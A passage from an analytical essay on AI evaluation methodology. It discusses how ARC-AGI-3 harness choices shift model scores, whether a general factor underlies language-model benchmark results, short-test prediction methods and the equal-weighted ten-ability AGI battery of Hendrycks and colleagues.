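The two tests of rule inference correlate 0.70 even though one uses grids and the other text, and so do the two tests of planning. Campbell and Fiske call this convergence. They also require discrimination, which means that tests of different abilities should correlate less than tests of the same ability, even when they share a format. That holds here, since rule inference and planning correlate 0.45 within a format and 0.25 across formats.

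If the parts of a score simply add up, the evaluator can calculate the size of each from the correlations. Tests that share neither ability nor format correlate 0.25, so 25% of the variance is common to all four tests. A shared format raises the correlation by 0.20, to 0.45, and a shared ability raises it by 0.45, to 0.70, so format accounts for 20% of the variance and the particular ability for 45%. These three parts add up to the reliability of 0.90, and the other 10% is measurement error. If the 0.70s and 0.45s were swapped, format would account for 45% of the variance and the particular ability for only 20%, but each test would still have a reliability of 0.90.

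If the evaluator has only the grid tests, all that remains of the table is two reliabilities and one correlation of 0.45. That correlation could arise because rule inference and planning have a lot in common, because some models are better at reading grids, or from any mixture of the two. More grid puzzles would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have this problem because they use a single format. Beger and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they gave models similar puzzles as pictures instead of text, which suggests that the effect of format can be large.

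### What the software keeps between moves

The method of testing an AI system includes the harness, which is the software around the model. The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results show how much the harness can affect a score.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours, and learning how the game works takes many moves. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send back any information it needs about earlier moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two ways to do this. The standard harness carries forward notes selected by the model. The provider adapter uses functions supplied by the model's developer, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories (compaction).

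In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both. The best result was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. As EconoTimes (2026) points out, these two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize's figures allow a comparison at the same effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
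|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

Extra thinking adds 24 points with the standard harness and almost nothing with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. Extra thinking probably helps more with the standard harness because the model loses its reasoning after every move and has to work the game out again each time. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The one that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

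A researcher who tested Astra only with the standard harness would have concluded that success at these games depends heavily on how long a model thinks. That is true of Astra with that harness, but it is weak evidence about what the games require in general.

### A low score for a strong mathematician

OpenAI had complained about the harness in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games. Two of its staff write in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the score puzzled them, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open since the 1970s.

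OpenAI looked through the model's attempts and found two features of the official harness that hurt its performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving it with a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 past grids. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, which its own products use, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

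OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own runs in September confirmed that the harness makes a large difference. Even after the change, GPT-5.6 scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would have scored on the same games, so the result doesn't show that the whole shortfall came from the harness.

The proof is also weaker evidence about the games than it might seem. It is good evidence that GPT-5.6 can reason, but an excellent mathematician could still be slow to learn video games. OpenAI's more relevant evidence is that, with different harnesses, the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and beaten a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended.

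Press comparisons that summer often mixed set-ups. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6's new 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the 38.3% came from the public games and the 30.2% from the hidden ones, where GPT-5.6 had scored lower. In September, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. TNW made the same comparison and later corrected it. With the standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in under two months.

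### When the harness changes the ranking

The December 2026 results, most of which come from Faisal, show that some models gain more than others from a better harness. Method variance matters more as a result, because a model's rank can depend on which harness the evaluator uses.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
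| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize reports 97.7% for Fable but doesn't name the harness in its list of results. Fable scored 81.2% with the standard harness, so the higher figure presumably comes from a run with the adapter.

With the standard harness, Anthropic's Fable leads OpenAI's Astra by 10.9 points. With the adapter, Astra leads by 2.3 points, and Fable's lead over Google's Argon shrinks from 31.4 points to about a quarter of a point. Part of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect, because models that solve nearly everything can't differ by much. A ceiling effect can't explain why Astra overtakes Fable, but chance could, since the score of Astra's predecessor varied by 3.2 points between effort settings with the adapter, which is more than Astra's lead. The safest reading is that the standard harness separates these models clearly and the adapter hardly separates them.

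It is harder to say why their scores differ on the standard harness. Fable may be better at learning games or at writing notes to itself, or it may depend less on seeing its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize says the games test exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. That list doesn't include remembering one's own reasoning, which suggests that losing access to it is an obstacle unrelated to the construct. By December, however, the organisers were describing the games, in Faisal's summary, as a test of "goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration". If the games should measure memory, a model that copes badly without help from software lacks part of the ability being tested. Messick's point about mathematical power applies here, because nobody can say whether a skill contaminates a test until they have decided what the test is for.

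### The model, or the model with its software?

Every ARC-AGI-3 score measures a model together with its harness, the software that shows the model the grid and carries out its moves. The model can't play without a harness, and someone has to decide how much of the game, if any, the harness records. The dispute is about how much the harness may do before the score no longer measures the model.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went much further than OpenAI. Their harness, Schema, makes a model write a program that describes how each game works, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, compared with 13% and 38% when the test was run differently.

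The highest of these figures is somewhat inflated. When GPT-5.6 scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score. If each run of a game were equally likely to score 0 or 100, this rule would raise the expected score from 50 to 75 without any change in the system. Such luck could explain some of a rise from 38 to 95, but not most of it.

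NVIDIA (2026) reported a similar rise for Claude Opus 5. Its agent system, AVO, gives the model lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that can intervene when progress stalls. The system completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, compared with about 30% for the model in the standard set-up. The 30% seems to be the score for the hidden games in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so the two scores probably come from different tasks. If the public games are easier for Opus 5, as they were for GPT-5.6, AVO added fewer than 70 points, though surely still many.

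Retained reasoning gives a model back its own thoughts, whereas Schema gives it a method of investigation that people devised. By François Chollet's reasoning about chess programs, some of the credit for Schema's score therefore belongs to its developers. Chollet makes a similar distinction between harnesses and settings. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings available to every customer.

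Custom harnesses can make a system look more capable than it is, which is a good reason to exclude them. One built at Duke University for a small set of public games raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. The harness evidently contained something that suited the first game, and an average over games like that one would have greatly overstated the system's ability.

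The line is not sharp, however. NVIDIA built AVO to speed up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, then connected the same agent to the games by changing the task-specific tools and the scoring. AVO does much more than preserve a model's reasoning, even though it was not made for the benchmark. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra, while playing, wrote out how the games work as logical rules in its own shorthand, which is close to what Schema had made GPT-5.6 do. A later model may do unaided what an earlier one needed software to do, so the division between model and harness also depends on which model is being tested.

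A claim about generality may depend less on whether the model or the harness produced the score than on whether the combination works on other tasks. A company that uses AVO with Opus 5 has a system that can both improve chip programs and learn the games, whatever the source of these abilities. But a claim that Opus 5 itself is general needs similar results from several harnesses, just as a claim about a pupil's writing needs more than one rater.

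### Equal conditions or the best conditions

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats all models alike. If every model has the same tools and notes, differences between scores come from the models. OpenAI acknowledges that a plain harness also makes a model's shortcomings easier to see.

A common harness also limits developers' ability to search for the set-up that gives the highest score. A developer that tries twenty set-ups and publishes the best result will get a higher score even if the results differ only by luck. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call this "benchmaxxing". TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 announcement after publication, though a researcher at another company told *Fortune* that scores often change in the last hours before a launch.

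The best argument on the other side draws on linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. A failure may come from a lack of ability or from a superficial obstacle to showing it, so Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons in which people and machines face similar obstacles.

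Firestone's examples concern image recognition. Researchers had found pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a neural network confidently labels as objects. Some of this apparent difference in perception came from a difference in the instructions. The network had to pick from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person could call the picture nonsense. When experimenters made people guess which label the network had picked, people did better than chance.

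On this view, testing every model with the same software doesn't guarantee a fair test. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that discards it handicaps them more than it would handicap a model trained to rely on notes. The Decoder also mentions a dispute in July over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. Chollet more or less conceded in his reply that the set-up had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

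The human baseline raises the same issue. The people who played the games for ARC Prize could remember their thinking from one move to the next, whereas GPT-5.6 in the standard harness kept only a list of moves and a few notes. The adapter is therefore fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people. An evaluator could also give people the model's handicap by having a different person make each move, with only the previous players' notes to go on. This would show how far below 48% people score under that handicap.

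Developers can abuse talk of competence by blaming any failure on the test conditions. But this excuse can be tested. If an obstacle hid the ability, removing the obstacle should raise the score without supplying the missing skill. Pfungst used the same logic in reverse when he took away the cue the horse was using. Astra's results with the adapter meet this standard fairly well, because preserved reasoning contains only what the model had already thought. Schema's results don't, because Schema also gives the model instructions for approaching the problem.

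The right test conditions depend on the purpose. Someone choosing a model to build a product on may prefer the common harness or, better still, the harness that the product will use. Someone who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous needs to know the most that anyone could get it to do. Each provider's adapter is different, which Chollet calls "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if evaluators report the settings and the cost. TNW reports that ARC Prize will now publish both results side by side. This seems the best policy, because the difference between them shows how far a model depends on its software.

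### What a failure is worth

Obstacles in a harness weaken the evidence from a failure. Take the same imaginary test as before, in which 20% of the systems are general, general systems pass 90% of the time and narrow ones pass 5% of the time. The probability that a system which fails is general is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.78} \approx 3\%.$$

Now suppose that the harness makes half of the general systems fail, and that narrow systems do as badly as before. The probability becomes

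$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.10}{0.86} \approx 12\%.$$

A failure still counts against the system, since it lowers the probability that the system is general from 20% to 12%. But an evaluator who concludes that failing systems are not general would now be wrong about one in eight or nine of them, instead of one in 39. A pass loses less of its value as evidence. The probability that a passing system is general falls from 82% to 71%, because a harness that hinders general systems doesn't help narrow ones pass.

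When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in the magazine *R&D World*. The models may have failed mostly because they could not learn unfamiliar games, but the later results suggest that some of the failure was due to the harness. Nobody could tell how much from the initial scores.

Removing the obstacles makes a failure more informative, but it doesn't make a pass conclusive. Buntz notes that ARC Prize did not regard even a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games are bounded and deterministic, unlike most of the world.

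An evaluator who can't tell whether a harness is causing a system to fail can try a second one. Suppose each harness makes half of general systems fail, independently of the other, and narrow systems have an independent 5% chance of passing with each. If the system fails with both, the second failure lowers the probability that it is general from 12% to about 6%. But if both harnesses discard the model's reasoning, they will probably make the same systems fail, and the second failure provides almost no new evidence.

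## Can a few tasks predict how AI systems do on the rest?

Even if a model's score stays about the same under several harnesses, it only measures performance on the tasks in the battery. To treat the score as evidence of generality, an evaluator has to show that models that do well on those tasks also tend to do well on others. Psychologists showed this for people by giving many tests to many people and studying the correlations between their scores. AI researchers now do the same with language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

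### A general factor among language models

Here are invented scores for five models on three tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Maths and coding scores correlate at 0.90, maths and history at 0.80, and coding and history at 0.60. To summarise the table, a researcher rescales each column to the same average and spread, then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Its weights are positive on all three tests, so it works as an overall score, and it accounts for 85% of the variance.

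If k tests all had the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share would be

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

A high percentage of variance explained mostly reflects high correlations between the tests. The average correlation in the table is 0.77, which gives 84%. The percentage also depends on the number of tests, since even three unrelated tests would give 33%. Factor analysis, a related method, gives lower figures for the same data because it counts only the variance that the tests have in common. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

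Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed models that looked like near copies and reported results for 591. The 12 tests included arithmetic, history, law, medicine and common-sense sentence completion. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

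The tests explain part of the difference from people. Half of Ilić and Gignac's tests had about 300 questions or more, which would exhaust a person but not a model, so chance had little effect on the scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The battery also had no spatial tests, which made it narrower than a good human one. But the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales are also narrow, and in people they correlate only 0.55 to 0.60 with one another.

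The standard deviation of scores on a typical test was about 20 points. If every pair of tests correlated 0.73, a model's score on one test would predict its score on another to within about 27 points either way, with 95% confidence. Using all eleven other tests would narrow this to about 21 points, but adding more tests of the same kind would never bring it below 20, because the rest of the variation is specific to the test being predicted. Averages are much easier to predict. The average of four tests would correlate 0.94 with the average of the other eight. A small set of tests can therefore predict a model's overall standing on similar tests well, even if it predicts the model's score on any one of them poorly.

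### What might produce the factor?

The simplest explanation for the correlation between scores is a shared ability that helps with every test. Ilić and Gignac think that models may share "a common underlying efficiency" in processing information and solving problems, much as some psychologists explain g in people. But they leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning learned knowledge and skill. A model trained on more and better text will know more law, history and ways to solve school arithmetic problems, so its scores will rise together even if it is no better than other models at problems unlike any in its training. Factor analysis can't separate the two explanations if the training data cover every subject in the battery.

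The correlations suggest that human categories of ability don't fit these AI models well. Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to form four groups, including fluid reasoning and reading, but the statistical model with those groups gave impossible values. They had classed HellaSwag, in which an AI model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, as a test of fluid reasoning, along with two tests of quantitative reasoning. But HellaSwag correlated only 0.45 and 0.58 with those two tests, and 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classed as a test of reading. This conflicts with Campbell and Fiske's rule that tests of the same ability should correlate more than tests of different abilities.

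Another explanation is model size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's number of parameters correlated 0.54 with its general factor score. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size. The evidence comes from 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning problems such as spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

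If model size were the only reason that scores on the subtasks correlated, removing its effect would leave them uncorrelated. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. A better measure of scale might explain more of the correlation, because parameter count ignores how much text a model was trained on.

Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI system's size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence its scores, with some measurement error in each score. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, instead of a straight line, because they can't rise above 100% or stay far below the rate for guessing. An ordinary factor analysis of the same data had produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. The structured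 model produced three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of leaving out size.

The thesis's own comparisons suggest that the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor and that adding information about size made little difference. A version with the curve but no information about size split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The split doesn't rule out a general factor. All three capabilities rise with size, so they probably correlate with one another, and Johnson and colleagues extracted g in people from correlations of this kind between narrower factors.

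Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict new results. For each subtask, the structured model estimated capabilities from the other 18 and used them to predict scores on the one left out. Among the AI models that scored highest on the omitted subtask, the average squared error, on a rescaled measure of the scores, was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Parameter count alone did far worse, with an error of 3.56. What the subtasks have in common predicts an AI model's performance much better than its size does. But the subtasks all come from one collection and are all multiple choice, so part of what they share may be the format.

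Release date could also explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer examined 19 well-known models on five benchmarks and found that the first component captured 90% of the variance. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component still captured 77%. Date explains even less of the factor that Ilić and Gignac found, because most of their models appeared within a few months of each other.

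Neither analysis controls for size and date together, or for how the models are related. Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few base models, so a good base model raises the scores of all the models built from it on every test. The 591 models are therefore weaker evidence than 591 unrelated people would be.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A shared ability should help with tasks that no developer has trained for, while achievement should help with tasks only to the extent that the training material covers them. If size or date explains the correlations, they should weaken when developers build small models for particular purposes, as they have done for grid puzzles.

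### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer also asked whether the factor has changed as developers adopted new methods. This table shows the results for four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
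| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that in the second period all the leading companies took the same approach, building larger models and training them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. In the last period, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved most on hard mathematics and science, so benchmark scores no longer rose together.

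This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to see what chance alone would produce. The first component reached 64% or more in one shuffle out of twenty, and chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models. Krakauer therefore treats the last row as a description, not a finding. The fall from 92% to 80% is somewhat better supported, though it compares only eight models with seven.

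Some of the fall may also be statistical, because correlations shrink when the models tested are close in ability. If two tests correlate 0.80 among models of all levels, the correlation drops to about 0.55 in a group with half the spread of scores on one of the tests, and to 0.32 in a group with a quarter of it. Recent leading models are close together, especially on old benchmarks where most of them score near the maximum. The tests might therefore correlate weakly among these models even if the relation between the underlying abilities had not changed.

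Krakauer finds further evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain after removing the first component. On the five-benchmark battery, 7 of these 10 correlations were negative and the average was −0.24, which Krakauer reads as a sign that models trade one capability against another. However, the average would be about the same without any trade-off, because subtracting each model's overall level means that a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the average remaining correlation is −1/4. The correlations between specific benchmarks are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated 0.59 with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic correlated 0.53 with programming, so there may be two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

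Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has looked at a wider range of benchmarks and reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Category therefore matters surprisingly little. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years correlate more highly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

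Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of using a computer, understanding video and playing the factory-building game *Factorio*. The first component explains about half of the variance, less than in the studies that used narrower sets of benchmarks. Even this share may be somewhat too high, because many models had not been tested on every benchmark and Epoch AI filled the gaps with the results of similar models, which tends to hide how individual models differ.

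A second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so a staff member named the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on programming agents, which suggests that a developer's priorities can shape a model's strengths and weaknesses.

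Epoch AI describes two situations that could produce the same general component. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" one, developers must work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent view. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, although such training could also improve performance outside those industries.

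A small battery would predict performance on the rest in both situations, but in the contingent one only for tasks that developers had also worked on. An evaluator could tell the situations apart by finding an unusual task that nobody had trained for and checking whether the general component predicted scores on it. Epoch AI points out two obstacles. Outsiders don't know which tasks are unusual for a model, because they haven't seen its training data, and benchmarks tend to become famous when the best models do badly on them. A famous new benchmark is therefore likely to look more independent of the general component than a typical new task would.

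### Recovering a long test from a short one

Prediction works best within a single benchmark. If thousands of questions measure much the same thing, most are redundant. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench used this redundancy to shorten testing. The first estimates a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, from 100 of them. The second keeps less than 3% of the questions in six popular benchmarks.

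Both rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people. In the version that Kearns adapts, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Here c is the chance of guessing the answer, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a question has four options (c = 0.25) and α = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has an 80% chance of answering correctly when the difficulty is 0 and a 34% chance when it is 3. Researchers estimate every question's properties from earlier models' answers. They then give a new model a few informative questions, estimate its ability, and add up its chances on all the others.

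This method depends on the new model resembling the old ones. In 2025, Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt tested a range of such methods and found that the methods became much less accurate for models better than any used to fit them. For those models, no existing method was reliably more accurate than averaging the results on a random sample of questions. Their new method was consistently more accurate, but by modest margins.

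To see why accuracy is lost, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 100 of which no earlier model has solved. The earlier models' answers don't show whether those 100 questions are slightly too hard, far too hard, or faulty. A new model that solves the other 900 could score anywhere from 90% to 100%, and the short test can't narrow that range. A random sample of 100 questions would include about ten of the unsolved ones, so it would give a rough but unbiased estimate.

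Kearns's experiment shows a similar problem between tasks. Kearns used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on a subtask to estimate how the subtask depended on each capability, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. With the structured model, the average squared error rose from 0.86 for the weaker models to 1.16 for the stronger ones. The error fell on 13 of the 19 subtasks, perhaps because the top models' scores are close together, but it rose from 0.48 to 4.84 on a puzzle about who is telling the truth and from 1.69 to 5.88 on a task about when somebody could have been at a certain place. An evaluator could not have known from the weaker models' results which predictions would fail.

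This is a problem for anyone measuring generality, because the models of interest are usually better than all earlier ones.

### Do abstract tests predict anything else?

The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to a direct test of a small abstract battery. They adapted three psychological tests for language models:

- In a version of Raven's matrices, the model completes a pattern of figures or of letters and symbols.
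- In a test of spatial working memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding boxes that it has already ruled out.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it has to discover a rule for matching cards, and then notice when the rule changes without warning.

Ten models' combined scores on the three kinds of task had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.97, but even 0.50 would be respectable for three kinds of task.

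The matrices alone were a weaker predictor. When Haznitrama and colleagues presented them as pictures, as psychologists do with people, scores correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. The same scores correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, which fits the idea that both tests measure abstract reasoning with visual patterns. If both figures were accurate, such puzzles would be a poor measure of general ability in machines, because scores on one would predict scores on the other and little else.

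Neither figure is precise enough to support that conclusion. The correlation with ARC-AGI-2 comes from six models, so the true value could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.99. If the correlation of 0.09 comes from all ten models, its true value could be anywhere between −0.57 and 0.68. Haznitrama and colleagues also calculated many correlations between tests and benchmarks, and some of those will be high by chance. The picture format is another complication, since the models did worse on pictures than on text in all three tests.

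Dhar and colleagues reach a more sweeping conclusion from a simpler comparison. They plotted models' ARC-AGI scores against user preferences on LMArena, and also looked at three benchmarks closer to everyday use: OpenBookQA (science questions), StackUnseen (programming questions), and a test of extracting names and other items from text. They report "limited correlation" and say that benchmarks of intelligence fail to predict what people care about. They give no correlation coefficient or margin of error in the text.

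A comparison of only a few models can easily miss a strong correlation. If eight models show no correlation, the true correlation could still be between about −0.7 and 0.7. A researcher needs about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and more if several come from the same family. These comparisons also usually include only well-known models, whose similar abilities lower the observed correlation. In 2025, most models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2, so their scores couldn't predict how they would differ on other tasks.

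The plots show that a higher ARC-AGI score doesn't always go with a better result elsewhere, but few people would claim that it does. They don't show whether ARC-AGI is a useful predictor on average. That uncertainty doesn't help ARC-AGI's advocates much, because anyone who wants to use the scores needs to provide evidence that they predict other results.

A test that predicts well how people do on other tasks may not do the same for AI models. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether the versions of their tests that were hard for people were also hard for models. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with people was about as high as agreement among people. For the other eight models, it was close to zero or negative.

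### From benchmarks to work

Most of these studies predict a system's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. People who ask whether a system is general usually want to know how well it would do on work tasks, which are longer and messier than benchmark questions and often have no answer key.

One partial test is whether benchmark scores predict results from METR, which measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number, using models that have taken several benchmarks to work out how hard each one is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, compares METR's results with the combined score and with single benchmarks. A single benchmark typically accounted for 62% of the variance in METR's results, and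 the combined score accounted for more. A few single benchmarks accounted for more still, but none had more than 13 models in common with METR's data, so this may be luck. Progress over time also inflates all these figures, because later models do better on both benchmarks and METR's tasks.

Another difficulty is that fewer and fewer benchmarks can distinguish between leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. When two models get nearly full marks, we can't tell from their scores which will be better at a job.

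A more direct approach is to test models on real work. For example, a small research firm could give several models tasks from its own projects and grade the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. Every model might fall short of that standard, even if they all score high on benchmarks.

The firm could not have learned this from correlations between benchmarks, which show only how models rank. If every model did half as well at research as its benchmark scores suggested, the correlations would be the same. To predict whether a model will be good enough for a job, an evaluator needs results from earlier models on that job or a theory of what the job requires.

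Benchmarks could also mislead the firm about which model is better. Two models might score the same on an index of benchmarks while one does much better on the firm's tasks. That gap might partly reflect the choice of tasks, since they all come from one kind of work. A law firm or a hospital might find a smaller gap, or that the other model does better, and would have to try the models on its own work to find out.

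## Does a large battery avoid the problem?

An evaluator who doubts that a few kinds of task can represent the rest can list the abilities that make up general intelligence and test each one. Two groups of researchers have proposed such test batteries for AI. Both start from ten human abilities, but only one adds up the results.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as retrieving things from memory, and divides those into narrow ones, such as quickly thinking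 of words that rhyme. The paper's test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
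| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call fluid intelligence "on-the-spot reasoning", so this component is a small abstract battery inside the large one. Two of its points are for deduction, two for working out what other people know or believe, one for planning, and one for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The other four are for induction, which they measure with Raven's matrices. They keep two sets of matrices private and present each set both in pictures and in words. In each format, a model scores zero below the median person, one point between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two points above the 90th.

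GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, half marks for induction, and none for card sorting. GPT-4 got zero for reasoning but may still have been able to reason to some extent, because the cut-offs give a model at the 49th percentile on the matrices the same mark as a model that can't solve any.

### What breadth fixes

A specialist would score low on this battery. A network that solved every visual matrix puzzle and did nothing else would earn 2 points out of 100. A shortcut on a single subtest also adds little. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point for understanding sentences, and accept a score above 85% on a large set of Winograd-type questions as strong evidence of that ability. A model that answered those questions by word association would gain one undeserved point.

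A broad battery also reduces construct underrepresentation. GPT-5 was weakest at storing new memories. In one test of this ability, a model reads a 3,000-word story and has to answer questions about it in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. No collection of grid puzzles would have exposed this weakness, because each puzzle contains everything the solver needs to remember.

### Equal weights are still weights

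Hendrycks and colleagues give fluid reasoning the same weight as every other ability, because correlations found among people may not hold among AI systems. The equal weights reflect "agnosticism" about which abilities matter more.

But equal weighting depends on how one divides the abilities. Three of the ten components concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. Another evaluator could reasonably treat memory as one ability, average the three memory scores, and give each of the eight components 12.5%. Suppose GPT-5 had a rival with a much better memory but weaker abilities elsewhere.

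| | GPT-5 | Imaginary rival |
|---|---|---|
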